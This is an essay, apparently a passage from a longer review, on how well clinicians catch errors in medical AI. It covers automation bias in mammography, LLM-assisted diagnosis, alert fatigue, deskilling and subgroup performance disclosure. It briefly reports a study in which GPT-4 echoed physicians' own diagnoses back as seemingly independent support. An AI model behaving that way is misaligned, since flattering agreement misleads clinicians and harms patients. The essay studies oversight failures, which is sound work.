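Physicians who rejected unsafe advice could still be influenced by it. Their noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. Physicians whose doses shifted most tended to ask for a second opinion. A nurse followed a script to try to talk each physician out of their decision in one unsafe case. Only two, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe recommendation they had meant to stop.

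Physicians stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which shows that they were suspicious as well as discerning. They score about 1.5 on d′, the measure of discernment introduced earlier, compared with 2.05 for the hypothetical clinicians who caught only half of a model's errors but rejected just 2% of its correct outputs. Stopping a safe dose isn't always a mistake, since nobody knows the best dose in sepsis and the physician may choose another reasonable one. But if only 5% of a tool's recommendations were unsafe, and physicians stopped them at the same rates, about seven out of eight recommendations they stopped would be safe, and staff might soon tire of checking.

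### Mammograms after a run of good advice

Radiologists did much worse in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment published in 2023 by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and were shown suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

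*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists rated mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong, especially if they were inexperienced. Inexperienced radiologists correctly rated 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists correctly rated 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These results compare right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than with unaided reading, so part of the difference comes from the help that right suggestions gave.

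Sánchez cautions that real products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on these ratings. But frequent errors should have made the radiologists suspicious sooner, so the high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem. Sánchez also describes another experiment, in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

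### Flawed advice from language models

Two recent randomised trials tested physicians trained in using AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who took part in summer 2025, after a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

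Physicians who were offered only unaltered advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who were offered some flawed advice. If both averages cover all six cases, and the second group did as well as the first on the three with unaltered advice, it was right in about 62% of those with flawed advice. That would be a fairly good result, but only about 70% of physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some may never have seen the errors. The physicians' course in critical evaluation didn't prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

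The 2026 trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used a similar design, with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. All of the physicians received flawed advice in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two cues helped, but only the traffic light gave physicians evidence about the individual case. Language models tend to share mistakes, so the light might not reveal an error that affects one patient group. For example, it could be green for wrong advice about a young woman if all the models had learned the same false association about young women.

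The form of a model's advice also seems to strongly affect whether clinicians catch its errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared ways of presenting a model's answers to physicians reading radiology cases. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, physicians who saw it at the top of a list of possible diagnoses followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw the model's standard output. The list may have been more persuasive because it looks thorough, even though people often recommend such lists to keep clinicians thinking about alternatives.

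Physicians also miss errors in routine paperwork. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary-care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and on average physicians sent two thirds of those without correcting the error. Only one physician corrected all four, while 90% of the physicians rated the drafts trustworthy.

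### What share of errors did clinicians correct?

Some of these results translate directly into the correction rate (c) and the false override rate (w). Chanda and colleagues' counts for dermatology questions give both rates. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of AI advice on Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), reports counts that give approximate values for both.

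| | Model outputs that were wrong | Correction rate (c) | False override rate (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 18% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 34% | 10% |
| Barrett's oesophagus study | 15–18% | 30–36% | 16–19% |
| Biro and colleagues | 22% | 33% | – |

The tasks differ too much for an average to be meaningful, but all the correction rates are under 50%. The 83% from intensive care doesn't belong in the table because it measures how often clinicians rejected an unsafe dose, which is easier than choosing the right one.

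In the earlier worked example, the model errs in 10% of cases in group A and 20% in group B. With the rates from Chanda and colleagues, the final error rates would be 16.0% in A and 21.6% in B. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 5.6, but only because review would add 6 points of error in A and 1.6 in B. The physicians in that study were right 70.8% of the time on their own and their model was right 87.5% of the time, so they often rejected good advice. Clinicians who know more than the model would do better, and these physicians probably would too on more familiar questions.

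### The size of the error

The intensive care physicians probably did so well largely because the doses were extreme, though none of these experiments varied only the size of the error. A physician can tell from the number alone that a dose is several times too high, whereas a wrong BI-RADS rating is one of several that a reasonable radiologist might give.

Group-specific errors usually resemble the wrong ratings. A performance gap typically means that a model makes ordinary mistakes more often in one group, so a false alarm for pneumonia looks much the same in a woman as in a man. Some of these mistakes will be glaring, and clinicians may well catch them. A radiologist who looks at the film can see a large collapsed lung even if the software misses it. But catching one such error doesn't tell her that the model makes it more often in that patient's group.

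Missed disease is harder to catch than a false alarm, because the software shows the clinician nothing to question. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Reading alone, they found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, but with its prompts they found only 39%. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time when using the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Although the sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, the drop is large.

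This matters for models such as CheXzero, which missed disease more often in some groups than in others. Suppose a model misses 20 of every 100 cancers in one group and 10 of every 100 in another. Readers who catch 71% of the missed cancers would leave about 6 undetected in the first group and 3 in the second. Readers who catch 39% would leave about 12 and 6, so the gap between the groups would double from about 3 to about 6.

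### Independent evidence and expertise

In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians corrected the model only when they already had the right answer. They saw 92 wrong answers from the model and kept their own right answer in 31 of these cases. In 44 others, they had also been wrong at first, and none of them went on to find the right answer.

Clinician review can correct fewer errors when clinicians and the model find the same cases hard. Working on their own, these physicians were right in about 73% of the cases the model got right, but only 52% of those it got wrong. Even if they had never abandoned a right answer for the model's wrong one, they would have corrected only 52% of its errors. The same limit applies separately to each group of patients. If a model misses cancers in dense breast tissue because they are hard to see, the radiologist's own reading is also least reliable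 there.

Evidence that comes from the model is a poor substitute for the clinician's own. When the model was wrong and none of its cited sources seemed to support its answer, the physicians in Chanda's study kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the model's answer, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support. But no source can truly support a wrong answer, so the physicians were probably reacting to passages that were on the right topic but didn't establish the point. For example, a textbook passage about a rash on light skin could mislead a doctor about a patient with dark skin.

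Experience helped the radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and training also seemed to protect the 20 residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging decisions. In the intensive care experiment, senior and junior physicians stopped a similar share of unsafe recommendations (83% and 79%). Juniors made up for any lack of experience by asking for help in 70% of trials, compared with 28% for seniors.

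Expertise can also make clinicians reject good advice. In the Barrett's oesophagus study, experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a right decision to a wrong one despite a correct AI suggestion. Clinicians experienced with a disease may also not know how it looks in every group, as Groh and colleagues' results for dark skin suggest. A hospital that relies on senior staff to correct a model would need to know whether they have seen enough patients from the group in question.

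### Deciding before seeing the advice

The intensive care physicians chose their doses before they saw the AI's, which gave them something to compare the advice with. Chanda's physicians also answered first, but they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong. Answering first seems to help most when the advice is obviously far from the clinician's own judgement.

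In a randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if physicians see a model's opinion before or after giving their own. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the model's opinion first scored about nine points higher.

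The order may still matter when a model is wrong. The researchers inserted no errors, and the model scored close to 90% alone, so deferring to it was usually a good idea. Physicians who decide first may be slightly less accurate when the model is right but more accurate when it is wrong. If so, deciding first is most worthwhile for the patients on whom the model is least accurate, provided the clinician's judgement about them is better than the model's. No trial has measured that trade-off by patient group.

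Everett and colleagues also found that the order of answering affected the model's diagnoses, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. When physicians entered their answers along with the case, all three of their diagnoses appeared in the model's own list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. So a doctor who tends to overlook heart disease in women, and who types in a different diagnosis, may get that diagnosis back with what looks like independent support. Clinicians can avoid this by deciding first and not showing the model their decision until it has answered.

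### Trust built on other patients

In Dratsch's experiment, radiologists saw ten right suggestions in a row before the first wrong one. The intensive care physicians also saw a safe recommendation first, but they had been warned that the tool was unproven, and a third of its advice was unsafe. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much the warning helped. Wariness doesn't always change decisions. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. It also cites an experiment by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind, so clinicians don't always over-trust AI.

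Trust is a particular problem with group-specific errors, because clinicians base their trust in a model mainly on patients from larger groups. Say a model errs for 20% of patients in a group that makes up 5% of cases, and for 10% of everyone else. A doctor who uses it for 20 patients a day will see about one patient from that group a day. Over ten working days, the model will make about 21 errors, only one more than if it were as accurate for that group as for everyone else, so she will have little reason to suspect the weakness.

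To learn about the weakness from experience, she would have to find out how each case ended and sort the results by group. Even then, after ten weeks she would have seen about 10 errors among 50 patients from the group, where she would expect 5 if the model were equally accurate for everyone. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had a much easier task, because they saw the AI's label for every patient and learned the outcome right after each case, but they still believed the labels.

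## Does attention hold up in daily practice?

In most of the experiments on wrong advice, clinicians reviewed a model's outputs for a short time, and between one in eight and one in two of the outputs were wrong. A clinician who uses a good model at work may see one error in 50 outputs and has to keep checking for years. In a *JAMA* commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warn that vigilance is an unreliable safeguard because people are apt to err, and they suggest designing AI tools to support it.

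### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. If a model rarely fails, its users may pay less attention over time and miss its few failures, an effect known as the vigilance decrement.

In the older vigilance experiments, people watched for brief signals, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray stays on the screen until the reader moves on. But people miss rare things even when they can look as long as they like. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when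 a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern among specialists. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in daily work was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six.

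The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Interruptions and a heavier workload in the clinic might explain part of the result. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain it, since the radiologists should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real.

The main reason seems to be that people who seldom find something demand more evidence before they report it, which signal detection theory calls a higher criterion. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in daily work (20% against 27%), although the difference could be due to chance. For someone reviewing a model, a higher criterion lowers both the correction rate and the false override rate. Demanding more evidence is partly sensible, because when 99 outputs in 100 are right, most suspicions are wrong.

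A more accurate model's remaining errors are rarer still. Suppose 50 of 10,000 women have breast cancer and the software flags 40 of them. Only 10 of the roughly 9,500 films it clears show cancer, so a radiologist checking those films is looking for cancer where it is about five times rarer than in the whole set. A better model can still greatly reduce the total number of errors, but an upgrade that helps most patients could harm a group it doesn't improve results for. The table shows how, using the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment. It assumes that the old model errs for 10% of all patients, and that the new one still errs for 10% of a group that makes up a twentieth of patients but for only 1% of everyone else.

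| | Model errors per 100 patients | Share that reviewers miss | Errors left per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, all patients | 10 | 16% | 1.6 |
| New model, most patients | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| New model, small group | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |

The new model is no worse for the small group than the old one, but reviewers miss nearly twice as many errors because their habits depend on the model's overall error rate, which is now about 1.5%. This is an inference from research on visual search, and clinicians reviewing a model may behave somewhat differently.

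Laboratory attempts to help people find rare targets have mostly failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, such as having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them. It also increased false alarms. Ordinary clinical work rarely provides anything similar to help clinicians notice a model's errors in one group of patients.

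### When a good model goes bad

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians notice when a model they trust stops working. Thirty German-speaking physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI they had been told was 96% accurate. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

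The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI output in the last block was wrong, so they corrected 58% of them. That is higher than the rates in most studies of wrong advice, but there were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have corrected 50%. Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy didn't decline, so they could still hear the difference, but they became less confident in their first answers as the AI got worse.

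Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so. Answering before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the last block, participants who did this were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

A real model would seldom collapse within 40 cases. The researchers also mismatched sound and picture in the last block, which may have confused people as well as warned them. But a collapse to zero should be much easier to notice than a performance gap. If a model has always been weaker for one group, there is no change to notice.

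### Messages, alerts and notes

In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary-care physicians sent most of the flawed AI-drafted replies to patients uncorrected. According to PcMED Project, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each flawed draft, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. More than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, so the poor result can't be explained by errors being rare.

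In real clinics, however, clinicians don't use most of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists pilots in which they used between 12% and 36%. In one pilot, they sent fewer than 3% of drafts with little or no editing. This is a better sign than the simulation, because an unsent draft can't mislead a patient. But clinicians also complained about the drafts' tone and relevance, so the figures don't show how often they rejected a draft because they had spotted a mistake. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 staff at a New York health system where the software drafted replies even to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which makes low use hard to interpret.

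Checking drafts also takes time, and saving time is a large part of their appeal. In a randomised pilot in Hu's review, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives a similar warning, based on 146,000 conversations between patients and primary-care physicians. A busy doctor can get that time back by skimming, but might then miss errors, as Biro's physicians did.

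Alerts have a different problem, because staff see too many of them. *Deciding with the machine* describes a ward nurse who receives the third sepsis alert of the night for patients she finds stable. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses alerts by reflex, which is known as alert fatigue. Dismissing an alert is usually correct. If one alert in 20 is genuine, a nurse who dismisses every alert without looking will be right 95% of the time, but she will miss every case of sepsis she hasn't noticed herself.

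Alert fatigue could affect some groups of patients more than others. The pneumonia detector described at the start gave more false alarms for women than for men. On a ward where 5% of patients have pneumonia, about one in six alarms for men would be genuine, compared with one in eight for women. Staff who stop trusting the alarms would have slightly more reason to ignore them for women, including women who have pneumonia.

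Clinicians may also fail to notice that an alert system performs poorly across patients, even though they can see when a score contradicts the patient in front of them. Sánchez cites a sepsis model whose weakness hadn't shown up in routine use. Hospitals were already using it when an outside evaluation measured its AUC at 0.63, not far above guessing.

The best evidence for human review comes from medical notes. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, report that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figure is for human review in general, so the reviewers weren't necessarily clinicians, but it shows that people can remove most of a machine's errors in routine work.

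Several things probably made this task easier. Errors were common, so the reviewers had no reason to expect an error-free note. A wrong word is also visible on the page, and a clinician who was present at the consultation can compare the note with their own memory. This kind of review might even make up for less accurate transcription in one group. O'Kane and colleagues cite evidence that speech recognition makes more mistakes with Black patients than with White patients, and a doctor who heard what the patient said can correct those mistakes.

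Newer software summarises the conversation as well as transcribing it, and its errors are harder to see. O'Kane and colleagues report invented content in about 1.5% of the sentences in AI-written notes, while about 3.5% of transcript sentences contained relevant information that the notes left out. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to remember what is missing. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* adds that a summary can change the emphasis of a conversation in ways that aren't apparent from the text. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing, much of it while tired.

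### Do clinicians lose the skill to disagree?

Long use of a model could also weaken the judgement clinicians need to correct it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who had begun using AI to mark possible polyps during some of their colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after it was introduced. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of those done before and 22.4% of those done after.

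The study wasn't randomised, and the fall may have other causes. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Another expert noted that the endoscopy department had undergone major changes during the study. Budzyń and his co-authors call the work hypothesis-generating.

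A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced endoscopists, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between the first and last figures almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between the endoscopists.

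The trial was too small to settle the matter. The confidence interval for the experienced group ran from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Pedersen and colleagues' endoscopists had also stopped using AI altogether, whereas those in Poland were still using it for other patients. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian co-authors suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring about permanent loss of skill, but less so about review, since a clinician who reviews a model is still using it.

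A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues comes closer to that situation, because its endoscopists worked both with and without AI throughout. Their detection rates without AI did not fall, according to *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), a letter from the research team. But the endoscopists may have improved with practice over the study's three years, which could have hidden a loss.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend to something else, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills that people need when the tool is missing or misleading. For a model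 that is weaker in one group, those are the skills of judging that group's patients without it. Clinicians who rarely see such patients have little chance to keep them up.

### Four conditions for real oversight

Some critics conclude that review often exists only on paper. Abulibdeh and colleagues call it "symbolic reassurance" in *Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* article of June 2026 (excerpted in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026). They argue that AI can spread existing inequities very widely, and that clinicians work under too much pressure to question it properly, especially in poorer countries where each clinician has a huge number of patients. They also argue that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer won't detect harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. CheXzero's errors were most frequent in one such group, Black women, and a radiologist might see only a few such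 patients in a week.

The article is an argument and doesn't measure how often review is symbolic. The results for medical notes show that review isn't always symbolic, and intensive care physicians showed the same by stopping most of the dangerous doses. Abulibdeh and colleagues want communities to be able to suspend harmful systems, and liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that build and deploy the tools.

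In a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) are more hopeful about the reviewer. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, they name four conditions under which a clinician's judgement can protect patients: the clinician must know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and be able to intervene in practice. They want hospitals to build these conditions into every stage of a system's life, from purchase to retirement.

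When a model is weak in a group that a clinician seldom sees, knowledge seems to me the most important of the four. Authority and the ability to intervene help only someone who already suspects an error. Time doesn't create that suspicion either, as the heart-sound experiment shows. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked and made the final decision themselves, but most didn't notice that the AI was failing. The researchers had described its training data and its accuracy in earlier tests, but participants didn't know how well it was working at that moment. The equivalent knowledge for a performance gap is the model's current error rate in the affected group.

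Clinicians can't easily work this out for themselves. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, many participants agreed that clinicians lack the expertise and capacity to monitor a model's performance. A hospital is better placed to do it because it can pool cases. Suppose again that a model errs for 20% of patients in a small group and 10% of everyone else, and that each of 50 doctors sees one patient from the group a day. In two working weeks, the model will make about 100 errors among 500 such patients, compared with 50 if it were as accurate for them as for everyone else. Each doctor will see only about two of those errors on average, but the hospital could detect the pattern if someone recorded how each case turned out.

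The four conditions leave out the clinician's own ability to judge the patient, which is the other thing most likely to be missing. A doctor who knows a model is unreliable on dark skin, but has rarely seen the disease on dark skin herself, needs a biopsy or a colleague's opinion more than she needs the authority to overrule the software.

Time to check the model's advice matters more once a doctor knows which patients to check, but she then needs much less of it. If one of her 20 patients each day belongs to a group for which the model is weak, a careful ten-minute check adds ten minutes to her day. If she didn't know where the model was weak, she would have to check its advice for all 20 just as carefully, which would take 200 minutes.

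## Does telling clinicians about a model's weakness help?

The obvious way to tell doctors which patients need a careful check is to measure the model's accuracy for each patient group and show doctors the results. American and European rules already encourage or require some such disclosure, although the United States is abolishing its model card. Few experiments come close to showing whether doctors correct more errors once they have these figures.

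### The case for a package insert

In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) compared how well three hospital models performed across groups of patients. One model predicts deaths in an American intensive care unit, one predicts the failure of transplanted kidneys, and one uses ambulance records to sort emergency patients by urgency. All three did worse for some groups than for others. For example, the emergency model found 86% of the most urgent cases overall, but only 67% when the patient's age was missing from the record.

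Roller and colleagues argue that models often can't be made equally accurate for every group, and that a model with a known gap in accuracy can still be useful, especially where clinicians have no other decision support. They want such models to come with something like the leaflet in a box of medicine, which would give results for each group, describe the training data and warn about groups that are probably underrepresented. Clinicians could then judge when to override the model, and developers would know what to improve. Roller and colleagues add that transparency "must not become a substitute for fairness".

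A medicine leaflet works well when it names a patient the doctor can identify and an action she can take, such as not prescribing a drug in pregnancy. A lower accuracy figure is harder to act on. Before it leads to a corrected error, five things have to happen:

1. Someone measures the gap and publishes it.
2. The clinician reads the figure and remembers it at the right moment.
3. She recognises that her patient belongs to the group.
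4. She knows which way the model tends to err.
5. She has better evidence about this patient than the model has.

If each of these happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would happen in only about a third of cases.

### Where disclosure can fail

Developers often don't publish results by group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that fewer than 19% of AI devices approved by the FDA report on age groups, and fewer than 4% report any information on race or ethnicity. Published gaps can also be misleading. When Roller and colleagues ran significance tests on the intensive care model, it did significantly better for White patients than for Black patients, but the difference between men and women could have been due to chance. In the emergency data, a manual check suggested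 that about 30% of the urgency labels were wrong, so the group results for that model are doubtful even where they cover many patients.

Clinicians may not read the figures, as ONC argued when it decided to abolish model cards. Hospitals could put the warning on the screen instead, but a notice that appears for every older patient could cause alert fatigue. Information about training data may also mean little to people. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of patients' preferences, respondents rated an AI trained mostly on data from White, male and wealthy people no differently from one whose training data they knew nothing about. Clinicians, who weren't surveyed, may draw more from such a warning.

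In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 941 academic physicians, 62% were concerned that AI would replicate human biases. But to decide which patients to check, they would need to know which groups a particular tool works poorly for.

A clinician can easily tell that a patient belongs to the group if the group is "patients over 80" and the patient is in the room. This is harder for a radiologist who has only the film. The radiologists in the study by Yang and colleagues could barely identify race from one. The emergency model is weak when a patient's age is missing, but a doctor who can see that her patient is about 70 may not realise that the software doesn't have the patient's age.

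The direction of the error matters too. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI’s trust in humans* points out that clinicians find it hard to judge whether an algorithm is biased, by how much and in which direction. Common performance measures often don't help. Roller and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.61 for all patients and 0.45 for Black patients. This measure combines the share of deaths that the intensive care model predicts with the share of its warnings that are right, so a doctor can't tell from these numbers whether the model missed more deaths among Black patients or raised more false alarms. The measure also tends to be lower when an outcome is rarer, and 9% of the Black patients died, compared with 13% of all patients, so part of the difference may not be a weakness of the model.

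A doctor who wrongly guesses whether a model misses disease or gives false alarms will check the wrong outputs. Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, and it classified 83% of Black patients correctly, compared with 87% of all patients. Its extra errors in Black patients were false alarms, which it gave for 11% of Black patients with normal hearts, compared with 6% of all patients with normal hearts. It found a larger share of enlarged hearts in Black patients (60%) than in patients overall (47%). A radiologist who remembered that CheXzero tended to miss disease in Black patients might look harder for enlarged hearts that this model had missed, rather than check its positive results for false alarms.

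A warning about the model gives the doctor no new evidence about the patient, so it helps little if her own judgement is no better than the model's.

### What a figure like "sensitivity 70%" leaves out

Even an accurate figure that the doctor fully understands describes a group of patients, but she has to decide about one patient. Suppose a leaflet lists a model's sensitivity as 70% in one group and 85% in everyone else. The model's specificity is 90% for everyone, and 10% of patients have the disease.

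Among 1,000 patients in the group for which the model is less accurate, 100 are ill and the model misses 30 of them. It clears 810 of the 900 who are well. The doctor therefore sees 840 "clear" results, and 30 of them, or one in 28, are wrong. For other patients, one in 55 is wrong. So the doctor learns from the leaflet that a "clear" result is about twice as likely to be wrong in this group, but it is still right 27 times out of 28.

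That information gives the doctor reason to order a second test somewhat more readily, but as in the earlier worked example, being more suspicious would help little on its own. To find the 30 patients the model missed, the doctor needs a sign that distinguishes them from the 810 it cleared correctly, and the leaflet doesn't contain one.

### Experiments with general warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings make people less likely to follow a biased AI. In three experiments, 616 students and online volunteers pretended to be clinicians. They diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. The task was easy enough that people working alone made few mistakes.

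An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other 10, which all had the same mix of colours. A real model might similarly always err on one type of patient. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some got no figure. The AI's true error rate was 17%. In the second and third experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment also included people who worked without AI throughout. The table gives participants' error rates on pictures with the mix of colours that the AI always got wrong.

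| | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1, no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

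There is only weak evidence for Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stating the risk of error works better than stating the accuracy. On average, people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who read "80% correct", but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.997 in the second half of the AI phase). The "20% wrong" group did make significantly fewer errors than people who got no figure, but only in that half. After the AI was off, the three groups did not differ significantly.

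The general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment, but almost none in the third while the AI was on. Across the two experiments, it reduced errors in that phase by an average of about eight percentage points. The information people received had a fairly small effect in each of the first two experiments, accounting for about 4% of the variation between people (partial eta squared of 0.043 and 0.039). In the third, it accounted for 14.5%, but mainly because people without AI did so much better. Even after a warning, people with the AI made eight times as many errors on these pictures as people who worked alone.

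The first experiment also shows that people can know how often an AI errs and still follow its errors. Participants who got no figure made the most mistakes, even though their estimate of the AI's error rate, 22%, was closer to the truth than either of the other groups' estimates. They seem to have noticed that the AI was sometimes wrong but not to have checked it any more carefully.

The warnings in the first experiment didn't make people reject correct advice, but anyone in doubt could easily check by looking at the colours again. A doctor who doubts a correct answer can't always check it so quickly. Warnings can also do harm when a model is fair. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less if they had read that it might be biased.

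### Habits that outlast the model

The errors after the AI was off matter because people may learn a model's bias and keep it. An earlier study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), found this with the same kind of task. In one experiment, participants with the AI got 35% of the critical pictures wrong, while those without it got 6% wrong. After the AI was off, the first group still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the second group. In another experiment, the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% afterwards, a fall that wasn't statistically significant.

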